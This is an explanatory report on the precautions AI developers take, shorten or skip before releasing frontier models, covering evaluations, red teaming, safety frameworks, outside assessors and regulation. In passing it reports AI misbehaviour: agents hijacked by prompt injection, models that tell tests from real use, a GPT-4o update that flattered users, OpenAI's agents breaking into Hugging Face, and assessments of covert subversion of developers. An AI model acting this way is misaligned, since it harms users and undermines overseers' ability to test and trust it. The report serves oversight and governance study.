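# Did frontier AI releases outpace security and regulation? The precautions taken, shortened and skipped before public release

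## The claim, and how a model reaches the public

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build such models. Public release means making a model available to anyone who signs up, whether through an app such as ChatGPT, through a paid interface that other firms' software can call (an API), or as downloadable weights (the numbers a model has learned in training). OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. A little over three years later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

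Many researchers, legislators and employees of these companies say that the products arrived too early. Much of the public shares the worry: in a September 2026 poll that the Associated Press cited in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast". A feeling about pace cannot show that a particular release came before a particular safeguard, though, and the complaint runs together three claims that can be true or false independently:

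- Testing and safeguards lagged behind release. Developers put models in public hands before they had found out what harm the models could do, or before their safeguards (trained refusals, filters, monitoring, account checks) worked well enough.
- Controls on internet access lagged. Developers let models browse, download and act online before they could limit what a model reached, or protect it from hostile instructions on the pages it read.
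- Regulation lagged. Models reached the public before any law set duties for the companies that built them.

Developers are responsible for the first two and governments for the third. A company could test a model for a year in a country with no AI law, or meet a strict law with hasty tests, so refuting one claim does not refute the other two.

### Early statements

All three claims were circulating within seven weeks in the spring of 2023. The best-known document is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.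 Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, so that systems following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. The letter therefore covers testing and regulation, but not internet access.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total had reached 27,565 by 5 May, and the Future of Life Institute's website now shows 31,810. The organisers admitted in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people had maliciously added false names early on, and that some genuine signatories agreed only in part. They also said the pause did not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market.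 The letter was about training the next generation of models, so it is weak evidence that its signatories wanted GPT-4 withdrawn.

Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) noted that the EU had since strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings, and the White House had called emergency meetings. These were steps towards rules, but none of them required developers to test a model before releasing it to the public.

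The claim about the internet comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the institute, who made it in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *The Case for Halting AI Development*, on 13 April 2023. In the excerpt published as *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, Tegmark recalled that safety researchers had for years named two especially dangerous things to do with an AI. One was to teach it to write code, since this is a first step towards a system that improves itself. The other was to connect it to the internet and let it visit websites, download material and talk to people. He commented, "Oops, we've done that already." He added a third warning, which he credited to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, against ever teaching an AI how to manipulate human psychology. He also said that capabilities had advanced faster than many people expected, while policy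 and even technical safety research had moved more slowly than he and others had hoped.

Twelve days later, Tegmark turned the warnings into a checklist in TIME magazine. *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023) lists four things developers of powerful AI should not do: teach it to write code, connect it to the internet, open it to other companies' software through a public API, or start an arms race. The actor George Takei then went through the items one by one in his newsletter. *Four Don’t Dos That We Already Did With AI* dates ChatGPT's connection to the web to 23 March 2023, the day after the date on the pause letter.

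Tegmark was reporting researchers' advice. A company that ignores such advice may be reckless, but it has not broken a promise by doing so. Not everyone accepted the advice. Fridman raised with Tegmark the view of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that companies should release models often while they are still weak, learn from what happens, and halt once they see signs of human-level intelligence.

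The other two claims were soon stated just as bluntly. On 7 May 2023, *Time is running out* (2023), a commentary in The Sunday Times, condemned the release of applications without proper safety testing, saying it made the public "guinea pigs" in a dangerous experiment. It then warned against over-regulation. Three days later, the Stimson Center's *AI Unleashed* (2023) described AI as "racing ahead of rules", with technology advancing exponentially and governance linearly at best.

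One could believe that AI releases had outpaced regulation without sharing the fears behind the pause letter. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here*, published on 3 April 2023, argued that existing systems were already hurting people and that government should address those harms with binding rules rather than wait for the industry to regulate itself. The research institute disagreed with the letter's signatories mainly about which harms should take priority, and hardly at all about whether the law was late.

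### From training to release

A model passes through several stages on its way to the public, and a precaution that works at one stage may be useless at another. The stages overlap in practice, and Bengio and colleagues describe developers going back and forth between them.

In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it yields a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. As precautions at this stage, developers can filter dangerous knowledge out of the data and guard the computers that will hold the weights. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (October 2023) urged US senators to require registration of large training runs and an audit of safety and security protocols before training begins. Any check this early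 is limited because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, and new capabilities sometimes appear without warning.

In post-training, the developer makes the base model usable by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct. Developers can also train the model to refuse harmful requests at this stage, and they usually alternate this training with tests. They then build the model into a product, with a chat window, filters that block harmful content, and tools. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with web access and other components. Connecting a model to the internet is therefore a decision about the product. The same model can answer questions in a text box in one product and work as an agent in another, which means it acts over many steps with tools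 such as a browser or a terminal.

A company's own staff often use a model before outsiders see it, which is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them, and says that governance of such use appears absent. A public product attracts complaints, press coverage and independent testers, but internal use produces no such signals, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). That paper draws a comparison with medicine, where a drug company must send its trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing, long before any sale. In most of the legal texts that *AI Behind Closed Doors* covers, "deploy" could be read more broadly than "public release". A test that ends the day before a public launch may come months after the company started using the model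 internally.

The main tests should come between post-training and release, though it is good practice to test at other stages too. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers measure whether a model could do serious harm, for example in hacking or biology. In red teaming, they deliberately try to make the model or its safeguards fail. Outside evaluators, such as government institutes and non-profits, may do some of this work, and the developer reports the results in a system card. Testers need time with a nearly finished model to do all this. If the developer keeps training the model after testing ends, the results describe an older version.

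Some developers then grant restricted access to selected, vetted users, which lets them watch real use on a small scale. Public release follows. A company that runs the model on its own computers can still add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. If it releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, it can do none of this to the copies already made, so every precaution that depends on its control has to come before release. Tegmark called publishing weights "an irreversible act" in his statement to the senators, and Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall an open-weight model and that users can strip its safeguards more easily.

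Developers keep updating a product after its release. They monitor use, fix faults, retrain the model and add abilities. According to Takei's dates, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to the web almost four months after releasing it to the public. A safety test from the original launch could not have covered that connection, so a major update calls for the same questions as a new release.

### Four possible outcomes

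For any one precaution at any one release, there are four possibilities.

1. Done: the developer or the government took the precaution in full before the release.
2. Done in shortened form: it took place, but with less time, fewer testers or a narrower scope than the same developer's earlier practice or stated plan.
3. Skipped although promised or customary: the means existed, the developer had committed itself to the precaution or the industry normally took it, and the release went ahead without it.
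4. Not yet in existence: at that date nobody had developed the test, built the safeguard or brought the law into force.

Only the third is skipping in the strict sense, which requires that the developer could have taken the precaution and had a recognised reason to do so. A shortened test may be a bad test, but that is a dispute about how much testing is enough, and settling it requires evidence of what the missing days or testers would have found. If a precaution did not exist, the developer did not neglect it. One can still blame the developer for not waiting, but that is a judgement about whether to release at all and needs a different argument.

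Whether a developer skipped a required precaution depends partly on when it released its model, because American state laws take effect at different times. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists three. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. A large developer covered by the California law that released a model in mid-2026 without a published framework would have skipped a legal duty. Releasing the model without an independent audit would not count as skipping a precaution unless the developer had voluntarily promised one, because the Illinois requirement would not yet apply. Voluntary promises are common. Bengio and colleagues count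 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

"Customary" is the least precise term in the scheme, because the industry is young and two or three releases hardly make a custom. The firmest comparison is usually with what the same company did for its previous model. A single release can also fall under several outcomes at once, for example if it had thorough red teaming, a hurried biology evaluation and no applicable law. Safeguards can lag behind releases even if nobody skips a precaution or breaks a promise, as they would if every safeguard arrived a year after the models that needed it.

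### Evidence that would count against the claim

Speed alone proves little either way. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) the timing problem takes the form of an inequality:

$$\tau_{\text{AI}} < \tau_{\text{response}}$$

Here $\tau_{\text{AI}}$ is the typical interval between important capability changes reaching deployment, and $\tau_{\text{response}}$ is the time it takes to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. Suppose a company ships a major upgrade every three months and a proper response takes five. The next upgrade then arrives before the response to the last one is ready. Even so, the gap between capability and control need not be growing, since the upgrades may be small, the safety margins wide or the new controls unusually effective. The gap widens only if capability rises faster than control,

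$$\frac{dC_{\text{AI}}}{dt} > \frac{dC_{\text{control}}}{dt},$$

and that comparison makes sense only with both on a common scale. Without an agreed scale, the practical evidence is humbler: the dates on which a model, a test, a safeguard and a law each arrived, and what the test or safeguard achieved.

Records of developers who finished their evaluations, acted on the results and only then released their models would weaken the claim about testing. Bengio and colleagues report some evidence of this. In 2025, several companies could not rule out, from tests before release, that new models might help novices develop biological weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards. Delayed and cancelled launches would also count against the claim. Grande reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (2026) that on 30 November 2026 the leaders of both companies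 pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. But these are the companies' own accounts, and restraint in 2026 does not show that the models released in 2023 weren't released too early.

Even when tests are completed before release, their results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in actual use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. Whether testing could catch up was still an open question in September 2026, when the Atlantic Council published *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?*

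For internet access, the best evidence against the claim would be a launch where limits on browsing and actions were already working and attackers then failed to get around them. A first year without incidents would be weaker evidence, because it could mean either that the controls worked or that few people had tried to defeat them.

Finally, a country without an AI statute may still have laws that apply to AI. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, although the US had no dedicated AI law. But the restriction ended within weeks, after informal negotiations, and Ramzanali and Lenhart treat it as another case of "regulatory debt", their term for relying on laws written for other purposes and industries. Older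 laws weaken the claim that releases outpaced regulation only to the extent that they cover the risk in question and officials use them in time. Governments may also have a reason to delay new laws. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

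## The precautions proposed before a release

By 2023, specialists largely agreed on which precautions AI developers should take before a release. That year Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent a survey to 92 experts in AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023) reported that 98% of respondents agreed, somewhat or strongly, that the leading labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission third-party audits, restrict how people use a model, and red-team it. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 practices in the questionnaire. But the statements were short, so an expert could endorse red teaming without saying how many testers it takes, how long they need, or what result should stop a launch.

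Companies then began to write such practices into safety frameworks. The first appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Twelve frameworks were public by December 2025, when METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the source of the counts below.

| Element of the framework | Companies, out of 12 |
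|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows its framework | 12 |
| Procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security of the model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |

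All twelve companies promised safeguards of some kind, but only nine wrote down conditions under which they would stop a launch. Two of them, xAI and the coding start-up Magic, set capability thresholds but did not commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing, so a weak test could leave a dangerous model below the threshold.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

Testers start with a way a model could contribute to serious harm, such as by helping a novice make a known pathogen. They turn steps in that process into tasks, give the tasks to a nearly finished model, and compare its scores with a reference, often the scores of human experts. They then judge whether the model could give real help to someone trying to cause that harm. METR found that the frameworks most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

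Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes Anthropic's hacking tests of October 2024. Newton Cheng, who ran the company's cybersecurity testing, launched a thousand copies of a model at once, each with instructions to break into a simulated computer or website and steal data. One copy reported success within minutes.

Such tests fail most often by producing a score that is too low. A model's score depends heavily on how testers word the request, which tools they supply, how long they let the model work and how many attempts they allow. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with invented figures. An imaginary model averages 47.3% under ordinary conditions, but reaches 63.7% when testers add supporting software, relax the limits on its time and output,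 and keep the best of five answers. If the danger threshold were 60%, the model would be judged safe under the first set of conditions and dangerous under the second.

One remedy is to test models at their maximum reasoning effort. In its system card for the August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI described doing this for capability tests, to get an upper bound. It ran its safety tests, such as those for disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest settings, because most people use the models that way. Even a maximum-effort result goes out of date, since users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to forecast how performance might improve over the following three to six months, and over one to two years for an open-weight model.

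Tests can also overstate the danger. A model may answer exam questions about viruses better than most virologists and still be unable to coach a beginner through weeks of laboratory work. Researchers measure that kind of help with uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. These studies take longer and cost more than a set of questions that a computer can mark, so they are among the first things a hurried developer is likely to drop.

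### Red teaming of safeguards

Red teamers try to find out whether a model's refusals, filters and account checks would stop a determined user. The developer gives them the model with its safeguards on, along with time, accounts and sometimes inside knowledge of the design. The red teamers report which methods worked and how much effort each took. The developer then fixes what it can and, ideally, asks them to try again.

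In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, by attacking it at OpenAI's request. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker because other defences stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. A checklist that examined each defence separately could easily have missed this attack. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand the system, but it did its red teaming on the product after OpenAI had released it.

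Even when red teamers find holes in a model's safeguards, they can't prove that none are left. They are few and work for weeks, while after a launch far more people attack the same safeguards for as long as they like. A developer can also underestimate a model's capabilities by testing them only with the safeguards on. A model trained to refuse or forget dangerous biology will score badly and look harmless, but a skilled attacker may be able to recover the knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want reports to state which safeguards were active in each test and whether the testers tried to get around them.

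### What 10,000 clean trials can show

Suppose that testers put 10,000 requests to a model and it never once does the harmful thing they are looking for. How safe is it? Let $p$ be the true probability of failure in a single trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

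$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With $n = 10{,}000$ the bound is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

If the failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000, there could be up to about 3,000 failures in 10 million similar uses. If 700 million weekly users each made one comparable request a week, there could be up to 210,000 failures a week. The true rate may be zero, but 10,000 trials without a failure don't show that it is. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure among the original 10,000 would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

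The arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble real use, which may be false in several ways. The trials may not be independent. Testing 10,000 rewordings of 100 basic questions is closer to running 100 trials than 10,000, and for 100 trials without a failure the bound is 3%. Users may also behave differently from testers. An attacker searches for one wording that works, uses it repeatedly, and may post it online. The failure rate in use then has little to do with the rate in the test. If a model can distinguish a test from real use, its good behaviour in the test may not carry over at all.

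The importance of the remaining failures depends on the harm. A company can reasonably accept 3,000 rude answers in 10 million, but not 3,000 usable recipes for a nerve agent. For the gravest harms, a developer therefore can't rely on trials alone and needs another reason to expect the model to be safe, such as evidence that it lacks the relevant knowledge.

### Thresholds, safety cases and the decision to release

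Developers use capability thresholds to decide in advance how they will respond to test results. They describe a level of ability and the safeguards it requires, then compare each new model with the description. Under OpenAI's framework in force in December 2025, a model reached the "High" level in biology if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI undertook not to deploy such a model until its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reached the "Critical" level if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI required safeguards during development, whether or not it planned a release.

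The wording of the threshold is weak because there is no standard measure of "meaningful" help. The company that wants to launch the model decides whether the help was meaningful, and it can also rewrite the threshold. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the British testing organisation Apollo Research, told Mint in 2024 that without hard constraints, companies can easily justify to themselves cutting tests a little short to keep up with competitors.

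In a safety case, the developer goes beyond comparing results with a threshold and writes a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer gives evidence for each step, and readers can challenge any step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arguments that developers typically rely on: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had that ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Capability evaluations support the first argument, and red teaming supports the second. The third is the hardest to test because it depends on knowing how a model behaves when it has no indication that it is being observed. As models become more capable, developers lose the first argument and have to rely on the other two.

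The same researchers, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, also graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%.

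These grades measure what the companies wrote down. A company may do more than its framework promises, or less. And nuclear operators have had decades to work out their practices, so Stelling and colleagues concede that low marks may be natural for a young field. The pattern within the marks is more informative than the totals:

| Part of risk management | Best marks found among the 12 companies, combined | Median company |
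|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

Most companies hadn't adopted governance measures that others already had in place. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero. Neither measure requires new research. In risk analysis, however, even the combined best marks reached only 39%, which suggests that some of the methods don't exist yet. Companies therefore have less excuse for gaps in governance than for gaps in analysis.

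Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks left companies discretion over major decisions. The frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final say. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, so if every company lowered its standards together, each could still claim to have met its commitments. Some companies had weakened commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. As a result, outsiders will often struggle to tell whether a developer broke its commitments.

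### Limits on users, tools and theft

A developer that isn't sure about a model can start with restricted access and open the model to more people if nothing goes badly wrong. OpenAI did this with the language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and the largest in November. Restricted access can also give defenders a head start, such as when security firms use a model good at hacking to repair their own software before criminals can use the model. The method fails when the chosen users are too unlike the public. A vetted security firm won't use a chatbot the way a lonely teenager or a fraudster does, so some harms will appear only after the wider release.

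Identity checks let a developer enforce its choice of who gets access. The developer asks for a passport, a payment record or proof of employment, and can then trace the account to a person and close it. But people can borrow, forge or buy identities, and approved customers can resell access. The checks also don't reveal what a user intends, and they shut out honest users who lack the required documents.

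Limits on tools and internet access reduce the damage when a model makes a mistake or an attacker tricks it. A developer can confine an agent to a list of approved websites, let it read pages but not fill in forms, run its code in a sandbox, or make it ask the user before it spends money or sends an email. Each limit also makes the product less useful, which creates commercial pressure to relax it. Even an approved website can carry a prompt injection, which is hidden text that can trick the agent into following an attacker's instructions.

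None of these limits helps if a thief takes the model itself. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on other computers and remove its safeguards. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and defined each by the attackers that a developer's defences could probably stop:

1. Amateurs, such as a hobbyist with a budget of up to about $1,000.
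2. Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts.
3. Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as a dishonest employee.
4. Routine operations by the world's leading cyber powers.
5. Top-priority operations by the most capable of those powers.

A developer climbs the levels by reducing the number of people and machines that can access the weights, encrypting them, limiting how fast data can leave the building, and screening its staff. These measures make the weights harder to steal. Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that getting there would take help from national security agencies. The levels are useful because they replace a vague promise like "we take security seriously", which could mean any of the five, with one that can be checked. But a good thief leaves no trace, so a company with no known thefts may have strong defences or poor detection.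 Theft is only a concern if the company keeps the weights private.

### The system card and the time to read the results

The developer should publish the system card on or close to the day of release, and explain in it why the release went ahead. Some releases have lacked a card. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the adoption of such documents as uneven, and adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A published card can also contain very little useful detail. If a company reports that its model did "worse than experts" without saying how many experts there were, what field they worked in and how much time they had, outsiders can't check the claim.

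STREAM is a proposed standard for how AI developers report chemical and biological tests of their models. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. For each test, a report should state which threat the test relates to, how testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, what the model scored and with what uncertainty, how humans did on the same tasks, and how the developer reached its conclusion. A report gets partial credit for a minimum answer and full credit for a detailed one. Developers may leave out details that would help a bioterrorist, provided they show them to an independent body and publish a statement from that body.

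Under one of the standard's questions, a report should state how long the safety team had to consider the results before the model's release. A general statement earns minimum credit, and full credit requires a rough figure, such as dates or a number of days. In the standard's invented example, the company finishes its tests by 23 December, the team discusses the results during the first half of January, and the company releases the model to the public on 25 January. McCaslin and colleagues regard a few hours or days as a sign of a hurried approach, and note that this has happened in past releases.

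A test score doesn't by itself settle whether to release a model. Somebody has to check whether a low score came from an incapable model or a faulty test, weigh conflicting results, and persuade the managers who set the launch date. STREAM also asks which results would have changed the company's conclusion, and whether the company registered these in advance so that it couldn't quietly move its alarm level after the test.

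STREAM grades the reporting rather than the testing, though, so a developer could earn full marks on the question about time by reporting that its team had one afternoon. That would still be progress, because anyone could then compare that afternoon with the weeks it might have spent testing its previous model.

### Monitoring, incident reports and withdrawal

Since no test covers everything, developers also prepare for failures after release. They monitor a model by running automatic filters over requests and answers, and their staff examine the accounts that the filters flag. The staff learn how people use the model, and can close an account or tighten a safeguard. A careful criminal can evade this monitoring by splitting a project into harmless-looking questions across several accounts. Businesses that handle confidential information may also refuse to let the developer keep records of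 their use, which leaves the staff little to examine.

Incident reporting lets other companies learn from one company's mistakes. It needs a definition of an incident, someone to report it to and a deadline. Pilots have long reported near misses so that other crews can learn from them. AI companies usually decide for themselves what counts as an incident, and admitting one is embarrassing, so voluntary reporting will tend to miss the worst cases.

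The last resort is to withdraw a model. To do this, the developer needs an older version ready to run, someone with the authority to order the switch, and contracts that let it cut customers off. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of release because it flattered users excessively. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model, as OpenAI acknowledged in the documentation for its own. Even when the developer controls the model, withdrawal can only prevent future harm, and users keep any instructions they have already copied.

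### Outside evaluators

A developer that tests its own product has an interest in the result, so most of the proposals above have a version in which an outside evaluator does the work and gives the public a second opinion. The evaluator needs access to the model, enough time, and funding that doesn't depend on a favorable result. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company invites outsiders because they can confirm or add to its safety claims, guard against blind spots and make risks more visible. Some governments also test models, under agreements that differ from country to country.

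The value of outside testing depends on which versions of a model the testers can access. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed developers about their practices, OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early versions and the final launch candidates, so they were not limited to testing an outdated model.

Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with the company. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey on the use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and how finely they distinguished between answers. METR concluded that the results provided little information about the overall level of risk. An internal reviewer might have spotted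 the same problems, but readers would probably not have learned of them.

A lack of time limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had only two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than that of human researchers.

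#### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months, so they can examine training, internal use and monitoring as well as the finished model. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to such a programme, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access" for the evaluators. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle was that the company should have time before publication to fix the problems assessors find.

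OpenAI announced the first agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies.

| Organisation | What it examines | Length and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
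| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward); a second assessment, of the monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | Duration not announced |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site; a follow-up of about eight weeks intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

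The terms for Apollo are the most detailed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes them at length. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

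OpenAI can't simply suppress a bad result from Apollo, but it has considerable control over how Apollo reaches that result. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. According to Zvi, Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones the public knows least about.

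The critics mainly complain that this is not what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages on Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees can tell an assessor what to look for, but a worried employee is unlikely to speak once the employer is involved.

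Other critics object to what the assessments cover. Zvi notes that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also quotes three safety researchers who regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. The three had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI had recently dismissed them. They have a quarrel with the company, but their description of the programme's terms matches the published terms. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Zvi welcomes the assessments as useful work by credible people but denies that they fulfil the pledge.

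OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In its statement to NPR, whose report Boise State Public Radio carried, the company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true. ITPro quotes a list of what assessors can receive, depending on their task, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems. Few outside testers of earlier models had comparable access. But OpenAI doesn't need an industry standard to interpret a promise of employee-like access, since it knows what its employees can see.

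#### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic had announced its own terms a month earlier, on 15 October, and they come closer to the September promises. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover.

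Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, whereas OpenAI restricts Apollo to approved employees. In return, the METR team can't share what it learns, even with other METR researchers who work with Anthropic on different projects. Anthropic compared the arrangement, with some reservations, to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. But a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose its examiners or send them away.

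Only METR has these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Its position is in some ways weaker than Apollo's at OpenAI. Anthropic initially resisted offering METR its terms. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

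## ChatGPT, Bing Chat and GPT-4: the first mass releases

### Slower releases, 2019 to 2022

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI released its language models in steps over months and explained each step. GPT-2, announced in February 2019, could do little more than continue a text, and OpenAI estimated that its output on familiar topics was reasonable about half the time. The company still held back the full model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, and automating abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but it hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss the consequences. It also said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

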